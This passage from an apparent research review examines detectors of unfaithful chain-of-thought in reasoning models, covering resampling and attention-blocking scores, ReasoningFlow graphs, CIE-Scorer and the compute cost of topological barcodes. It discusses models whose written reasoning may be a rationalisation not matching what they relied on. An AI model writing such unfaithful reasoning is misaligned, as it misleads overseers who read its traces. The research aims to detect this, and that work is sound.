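The score was only weakly related to correctness. The table uses Cliff's δ, which is the chance that a random wrong answer has a higher score than a random right one, minus the chance that it has a lower score. A value of 0 means the two chances are equal.

| Unfaithfulness of | Mathematics | Harder mathematics | Several facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | −0.12 | −0.12 | +0.25 |
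| Whole trace | +0.19 | +0.15 | −0.18 |

The signs change between datasets, so the score does not only detect wrong answers. A measure of faithfulness should have this property, but a noisy measure could give the same result. The model's uncertainty about the answer is a more serious rival explanation, because it had a rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.80 with the answer's unfaithfulness. An uncertain prediction may change more when part of the context is removed.

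The semantic graph is probably not the main source of error. Three language models extracted graphs from the same mathematics traces, and the arrows in these graphs agreed with an average F1 of 0.92 to 0.95. This shows that the three models interpreted the text similarly, but not that the model that wrote the traces used the steps that way. Training for a lower score had little effect. On mathematics, the modified training gave 19.7%, compared with 19.8% after ordinary training and 17.3% before any training.

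### Do causal scores follow the written argument?

*ReasoningFlow* tests whether text and computation match on longer traces. It turns each trace into a graph of steps and labels the links between them, such as from a premise to a result or from a plan to the step that carries it out. Human annotators agreed closely on 31 traces, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92 for the links, where 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini models then annotated 1,260 traces. Their links matched the human ones with an F1 of 0.65, or 0.87 when people corrected the model's output instead of annotating from scratch.

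The researchers then used the attention-blocking scores of Bogdan and colleagues to predict these links. On competition mathematics by the reasoning model QwQ-32B, the scores did better than random guessing, but not significantly better than linking each step to the nearest steps before it. Almost all of their apparent success could therefore come from distance, because nearby steps affect one another more and also tend to be linked in the argument.

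The finding may mean that the text misrepresents what the model relied on. If a step cites a result from 40 steps earlier, but blocking that result changes nothing, the model may have obtained the result another way. The paper describes the finding as a gap between the written structure and its mechanistic interpretation, and calls closing this gap crucial for faithful reasoning models.

A faulty measure seems the more likely explanation. Blocking agrees only weakly even with resampling, so we shouldn't expect it to match the written links closely. It can also detect changes in wording that don't affect the argument, and miss a premise that the trace repeats elsewhere. The annotations would also cause some mismatch, because Gemini makes mistakes and because links to plans and reflections need not mark logical dependence. Competition problems are hard enough that the model probably needs much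 of its written working, so a mismatch throughout these traces is weak evidence that the working is a rationalisation.

The written graph may be more useful for finding suspicious cases. In the reasoning models, 79.6% of the wrong steps had no route to the final answer, often because they belonged to abandoned attempts. A trace that records an abandoned mistake may be faithful, although *ReasoningFlow* treats the weak link between errors and wrong answers as a sign of unfaithfulness. Another 14.4% of the wrong steps led to a wrong answer. The remaining 6.0% are better candidates for unfaithfulness, because the wrong step supports a correct answer in the text. For example, one model computed a hypotenuse of 16 and then wrote 13. Some of these cases may have innocent explanations, such as errors that cancel out or a mistake by the model that judged the steps.

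Two further tests could help tell whether a mismatch between the causal scores and the written links comes from unfaithful text or a faulty measure. Researchers could compare linked and unlinked steps that are the same distance apart, to see whether their scores still differ. They could also compute the scores for the small arithmetic models of Wang, Alazali and Zhong, which are known to either work step by step or skip the middle expression. If the scores matched the written links only in the models that work step by step, a mismatch in a larger model would be much stronger evidence of unfaithfulness.

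## The cost of long traces and the cheaper substitutes

An automatic check would be most useful for long traces, which people are least likely to read closely, but these also take the most computation to analyse. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step mattered in traces from small Qwen3 models. To limit the computation, they excluded the 19% of reasoning-mode traces that had more than 600 steps.

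Directness takes little compute for a trace of any length, because it needs only one distance per step and one from start to end. Barcodes and dependency graphs take much more because they relate each part of a trace to many others.

### Pairs and triangles

The traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. A set of n points has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triangles, so doubling the length of a trace gives about four times as many pairs and eight times as many triangles.

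| Points in the cloud | Number of points | Pairs | Triangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five phases | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Sentences | 144 | 10,296 | 487,344 |
| Every tenth token | 421 | 88,410 | 12.3 million |
| Every token | 4,208 | 8.9 million | 12.4 billion |
| Every token of a longer trace | 32,000 | 512 million | 5.5 trillion |

Computing H0 doesn't require the triangles, because clusters merge along edges and only the n − 1 edges of the minimum spanning tree matter. A standard algorithm builds this tree one point at a time and stores only a few numbers per point. For 32,000 tokens, it would compute about 512 million distances but keep only 31,999 edges.

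Computing H1 requires triangles because a loop ends when triangles fill it, and without them every loop would look like a permanent hole. Many algorithms have to list the shapes one dimension higher than the features they look for, as Brehm and Hardering (2018) explain in *Sparips*. Computing features of every dimension for n points would involve up to 2ⁿ shapes, which they consider infeasible beyond about 40 points. Researchers therefore usually stop at H1 or H2.

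The standard algorithm builds a large matrix recording which edges bound which triangles, then simplifies it column by column. In the worst case, its running time grows with the cube of the number of shapes. For a trace of length n, the number of triangles grows with n³, so the worst-case time for H1 grows with n⁹, and a trace twice as long could take 512 times as long to process. Brehm and Hardering report that in practice the time often grows only in proportion to the number of shapes, in which case doubling the trace would multiply the time by eight.

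### What the software avoids storing

Memory can become the limit before running time does. If each triangle takes 16 bytes (three labels and a scale), a list of every triangle takes 8 MB for 144 sentences, 199 GB for 4,208 tokens and 87 TB for 32,000 tokens.

Ulrich Bauer's program Ripser never makes this list. It keeps the table of distances, which takes about 35 MB for 4,208 tokens, and works out triangles from it as needed. It also uses a version of the matrix with one column per edge instead of one per triangle, which gives the same barcode and, for 4,208 tokens, cuts the number of columns from 12.4 billion to 8.9 million. *GPU-Accelerated Computation of Vietoris-Rips Persistence Barcodes* (2020), which describes a version of Ripser for graphics processors, explains that having fewer columns lowers the memory needed.

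Ripser saves more memory by discarding the simplified columns. It keeps a much smaller record of which columns it combined and recomputes a column when necessary. *Ripser* (2019) also describes a shortcut for triangles that fill a loop at the same scale where the loop appears. The program can identify many of these triangles from the distances and skip them.

*Algebraic Topology for Data Scientists* (2023) reports that in Bauer's benchmark, Ripser computed barcodes up to H2 for 192 points on a sphere in 1.2 seconds, using 152 MB. Those points form about 56 million shapes (points, edges, triangles and tetrahedra). The H1 barcode for 144 sentences involves only about half a million, so it should take a fraction of a second. If time grew in proportion to the number of shapes, H1 barcodes would take about four and a half minutes for 4,208 tokens and about 32 hours for 32,000. These estimates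 are probably optimistic, but sentence-level barcodes still seem to need no approximation.

### Storing activations and attention

One activation in Llama-3.1-8B takes 8 KB at two bytes per number. A single layer of a 4,208-token trace therefore takes 34 MB, and all 32 layers take 1.1 GB. A benchmark of 1,000 such traces would need 1.1 TB. Storing only the average activation for each sentence takes 38 MB per trace across all layers, and a researcher can compute these averages while the model runs and discard the individual activations.

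Attention weights take much more space. The Qwen model that Bogdan and colleagues used has 1,920 heads, and each head has a weight for every pair of a token and one before it. Storing these weights takes 34 GB for 4,208 tokens and about 2 TB for 32,000. The researchers average each head's weights into a table with one entry per pair of sentences, which reduces the 34 GB to about 40 MB.

### Pooling and thinning

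The simplest way to shorten a trace is to average its activations over sentences or phases. An average keeps the general location of a passage but loses the movement within it. If every token lies within a distance r of its sentence's average, the stability theorem limits the change in any bar's endpoint to 2r, but this bound is weak when activations vary a lot within a sentence. A trace reduced to five phase averages is almost useless for H1, since a loop needs at least four points.

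Taking every tenth token, as Gjølbye and colleagues did for path measures, keeps real activations in their original order and cuts the number of triangles to about a thousandth. But it can miss a short excursion. If a model writes a five-token sentence such as "Wait, that is wrong", there is a 50% chance that the sample includes none of those tokens.

Computing only H0 keeps every cluster bar exactly but omits the loops. This may matter little for reasoning traces, because nobody has established what a loop in a trace means.

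### Landmarks and subsamples

Farthest-first selection picks a small set of points, called landmarks, that cover the cloud. It starts anywhere and repeatedly adds the point farthest from those already chosen. *Approximating persistent homology for a cloud of n points* (Kurlin, 2013) proves that if the last landmark was a distance r from the nearest earlier one, every endpoint in the landmarks' barcode is within 2r of its counterpart in the full barcode. Finding 200 landmarks among 4,208 tokens takes about 840,000 distance calculations, and the landmarks form only 1.3 million triangles.

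The guarantee is useful only if r is small compared with the lengths of the bars. If r is 0.1, each endpoint can move by 0.2, so a loop's bar could shrink from 0.41 to 0.01. The number of landmarks needed for a given error depends heavily on the data's intrinsic dimension. Halving r takes about four times as many landmarks in two dimensions, but about a thousand times as many in ten. A trace with a few thousand tokens soon has too few points to choose from.

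The proof also assumes that a direct route between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. Cosine distance, which Tan and colleagues used for their text barcodes, doesn't satisfy this assumption. For vectors at 0°, 45° and 90°, the direct distance from the first to the last is 1, but the two shorter steps add up to 0.59. The angle between vectors does satisfy it, and because it ranks all pairs in the same order as cosine distance, it gives the same bars on a relabelled scale.

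A witness complex also builds its edges and triangles on landmarks, but it includes an edge or triangle only if one of the remaining points, called its witness, is close enough to it. This uses more of the data, but Graf, Pellizzoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Flood Complex*, warn that the complex can still lose small features and needs a carefully chosen distance limit.

Another approach is to draw many random samples and average their results. Barcodes are hard to average directly, so *Subsampling Methods for Persistent Homology* (Chazal, Fasy and colleagues, 2014) converts each one into a landscape. Every bar becomes a tent half as high as the bar is long, and the landscape is the outline of the highest tents. One hundred samples of 144 tokens contain about 49 million triangles in total, compared with 12.4 billion for the full cloud.

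The average landscape is much less sensitive to outliers than the full barcode. Suppose one of the 4,208 tokens moves 10 units away from the rest. The full barcode could gain a bar of length 10, but by Chazal and colleagues' theorem the average can change by at most 144 × 10/4,208, or about 0.34. But the average may miss features that depend on only a few tokens. If a loop depends on four particular tokens, a sample of 144 has less than a one in 700,000 chance of containing all four. When a trace depends on a single sentence, as some of Bogdan and colleagues' traces did, the outliers may be the tokens worth keeping.

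### Sparse complexes and the Flood complex

Sparse complexes keep every point at small scales and remove points as the scale grows. Two points 0.01 apart are worth distinguishing at scale 0.02 but are practically the same at scale 5. In *Linear-Size Approximations to the Vietoris-Rips Filtration*, Sheehy (2013) removes a point once a neighbour can replace it, after slightly enlarging the distances so that the removal doesn't change the clusters or loops. The number of shapes then grows only in proportion to the number of points, n, and building the complex takes time proportional to n log n.

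Every birth and death is within a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε) of its true value, and the user can choose any ε up to 1/3. With ε = 0.1 the factor is 1.25, so a loop that lasts from 1 to 1.41 could appear as late as 1.25 or end as early as 1.13, so it might vanish. With ε = 0.05 the factor is 1.11, and the same loop would last for at least 0.16.

However, greater precision requires many more triangles. Sheehy's bound on the number of triangles per point is (1/ε) raised to a power proportional to the doubling dimension d. This dimension is the smallest whole number for which 2^d balls of half the radius can cover any ball. If the power is 2d, ε = 0.05 and d = 10, the bound is about 10²⁶ triangles per point. The complete list for a trace of 4,208 tokens has only 12.4 billion triangles in total, so at this length the guarantee of linear growth doesn't show that the approximation needs fewer triangles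 than the complete list.

Brehm and Hardering knew of no implementation of Sheehy's method in 2018, so they wrote a simpler one. They found that the number of shapes usually grows linearly only in very small dimensions, although the method still tends to save time in higher dimensions. They also draw error bars on each feature to separate features that must exist in the full barcode from those the approximation might have created. A study that approximates barcodes of reasoning traces could use the same error bars.

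The Flood complex is a newer method designed for large point clouds in few dimensions. It connects the landmarks with a Delaunay triangulation, which in the plane is a mesh of triangles with no landmark inside any triangle's circumscribed circle. It then grows balls around all the original points and adds each part of the mesh once the balls cover it completely. The mesh stays small, but the scale at which each part is added depends on the whole cloud. Graf and colleagues computed barcodes up to H2 for several million points in three dimensions.

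This advantage disappears for raw activations. In the worst case, the number of shapes in the mesh grows with the number of landmarks raised to the power d/2, rounded up, where d is the number of dimensions. That power is 2 in three dimensions and 5 in ten. In 4,096 dimensions, 200 landmarks will normally produce a mesh that contains every possible triangle, so the Delaunay step saves no computation. A researcher could first reduce the activations to a few dimensions, as Gardner and colleagues did with grid cells, but that would discard information. Also, Graf and colleagues have proved only for points in the plane that the resulting barcode approximates the full one, though they expect the proof to extend beyond the plane.

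### The cost of a causal graph

Measuring which sentences influence the answer can take far more computation than computing a barcode. Bogdan and colleagues generate 100 continuations from each sentence. A continuation is on average about half as long as the trace, so for a trace with 144 sentences and an average continuation of 2,104 tokens, the method generates about 30 million tokens (144 × 100 × 2,104), or 7,200 times the length of the trace. At 2,000 tokens per second, this would take more than four hours.

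This count already includes a saving, because each set of continuations serves two comparisons. For example, the continuations that keep sentence 12 are also the ones that start just before sentence 13. The total still grows with the square of the trace's length, because a longer trace has more starting points and longer continuations. A trace of 32,000 tokens with sentences of the same length would need about 1.8 billion tokens of continuations.

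Even 100 continuations give only rough estimates. When an answer appears in about half of them, its share has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the difference between two such shares has a standard error of 7 points. Excluding replacements that mean the same as the original leaves fewer continuations, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten remain. With ten, the standard error of a share is 16 points. The problem is worst for calculations, because the model often writes the same calculation again. If only 5% of replacements differ in meaning, getting 100 useful ones takes 2,000 continuations.

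Blocking attention takes one extra pass over the trace per sentence. For 144 sentences, the model processes about 600,000 tokens, a fiftieth of the number needed for resampling. It also processes them in parallel, whereas resampling generates tokens one at a time. But the two methods agreed only weakly, so blocking doesn't produce the same graph as resampling.

### Cheaper estimates of sentence importance

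The obvious way to reduce computation is to sample fewer continuations. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) estimates the quality of a proposed solution to a research-level mathematics problem by how well a model does when it builds on that solution. With eight or more attempts, the estimates differed from those based on 64 attempts by less than 0.05 on average. Eight were probably enough because most solutions helped almost always or almost never. If a solution helped half the time, an estimate from eight attempts would be off by about 14 percentage points on average. A sentence's importance is harder to estimate because it is the difference between two such shares, and is often smaller than the error in each. *Forking-token* studies, which resample at every token, have the same difficulty, and *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) cites evidence that much of the apparent variation between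 tokens is sampling noise.

Du and colleagues get more precise estimates from the same number of continuations by pooling neighbouring steps. They generate 50 continuations per step and assume that the chance of reaching the original answer stays constant over stretches of the trace, with occasional jumps. If ten steps in a row have the same chance, their 500 continuations give a standard error of about 2 percentage points, compared with 7 for a single step. An algorithm finds the likely jumps, and a step counts as consequential if there is at least a 95% probability that it changed the chance by more than 10 points. The method works less well if many small steps gradually build up to an answer.

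A smaller model could also write the continuations. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) fine-tunes a small model for this and corrects for the difference between the two models with importance weights. If the small model is twice as likely as the large one to write a certain continuation, that continuation gets half the weight. These corrections multiply with each token, so a difference of just 1% per token, always in the same direction, would grow to a factor of over a billion in 2,104 tokens. A few continuations could then dominate the estimate. The paper relies on the two models being similar and mainly uses the results to rank possible next steps, which is easier than measuring each step's effect.

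The option that takes the least compute is to have a language model read the trace and guess which steps matter. Du and colleagues compared such guesses with their measurements. Capable models did better than a baseline that used only how common consequential steps are, but fell well short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. Fine-tuning a model for the task helped a lot on traces with wrong answers but much less on traces with correct ones, where rationalisation is hardest to spot and good guesses would be most useful.

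One example shows why the text may not be enough. In a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and its chance of reaching its final answer didn't change. It later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%. The two sentences look equally important, but only the second led the model to a sign error.

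We could also try to save computation by first resampling from the start of the trace. If nearly all of 50 continuations reach the same answer, no single step can raise the chance of that answer much, and the check uses only about 210,000 tokens. But this doesn't show that the trace is rationalised. In Du and colleagues' data, 61% of responses with reasoning mode were more likely than not to be correct from the first step onwards, compared with 24% without it. They describe these problems as "effectively solved before the response begins". But the continuations include new reasoning, so the model may be good at working out the answer as it writes. Skipping these traces would exclude many that the answer depends on.

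### Tracing circuits at selected tokens

Attribution graphs also become too large on long traces. CIE-Scorer, the detector in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, reduces their size by tracing only a few important tokens per sentence. Compared with CRV's full tracing, it traced 62.4% to 68.6% fewer tokens and used 48.3% to 55.2% less peak memory. CRV ran out of memory on two of the four datasets, even on an 80 GB GPU, so its true peak there is unknown. On the other two datasets, CIE-Scorer cut running time by 67.6% and 46.7%.

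Selecting the tokens also takes compute, because the model has to rewrite the rest of the sentence after each substitution. If half the tokens in a 29-token sentence are candidates and each requires 15 new tokens on average, selection generates about seven times as many tokens as the trace contains. Resampling requires 7,200 times as many.

The method of selecting tokens affects detection accuracy. CIE-Scorer averaged 75.5% over the four datasets, but only 65.5% when it selected tokens by the model's uncertainty alone and 69.0% when it selected them by the effects of substitutions alone. None of these tests compares the selected tokens with all tokens in the same detector. Comparing CIE-Scorer with CRV doesn't isolate the effect of selection either, because the two differ in other ways too.

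### Preserving the barcode and preserving detection

An approximation can preserve a barcode well and still make a detector worse. Suppose a detector uses the total length of the bars in a trace's H0 barcode, which is 110 for an unfaithful trace and 100 for a faithful one. An approximation accurate to a factor of 1.25 could reverse their order. Conversely, averaging over sentences may change the barcode considerably but improve the detector by removing variation between tokens that only adds noise.

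The theorems for landmarks, subsamples and sparse complexes concern only the accuracy of the barcode or landscape. Graf and colleagues found that barcodes from larger clouds helped to classify complex three-dimensional objects, but this is little evidence about reasoning. None of the faithfulness detectors in the previous sections uses a barcode, so there is no exact version to compare an approximation with. Among the other substitutes, the phase averages in Wang and colleagues' VERITAS and the selected tokens in CIE-Scorer have been tested against faithfulness labels, though neither study ran the same detector at full resolution.

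That comparison would take little compute for barcodes. A trace of 400 tokens has about 10.6 million triangles, fewer than the shapes in Bauer's benchmark. Researchers could compute exact and approximate barcodes for short labelled traces, train the same classifier on each, and compare the AUROCs on held-out questions. They should also include a probe on a single activation, which takes almost no extra compute once the model has run. If adding the exact barcode doesn't improve on the probe's AUROC for short traces, there is little reason to approximate the barcode for long ones.
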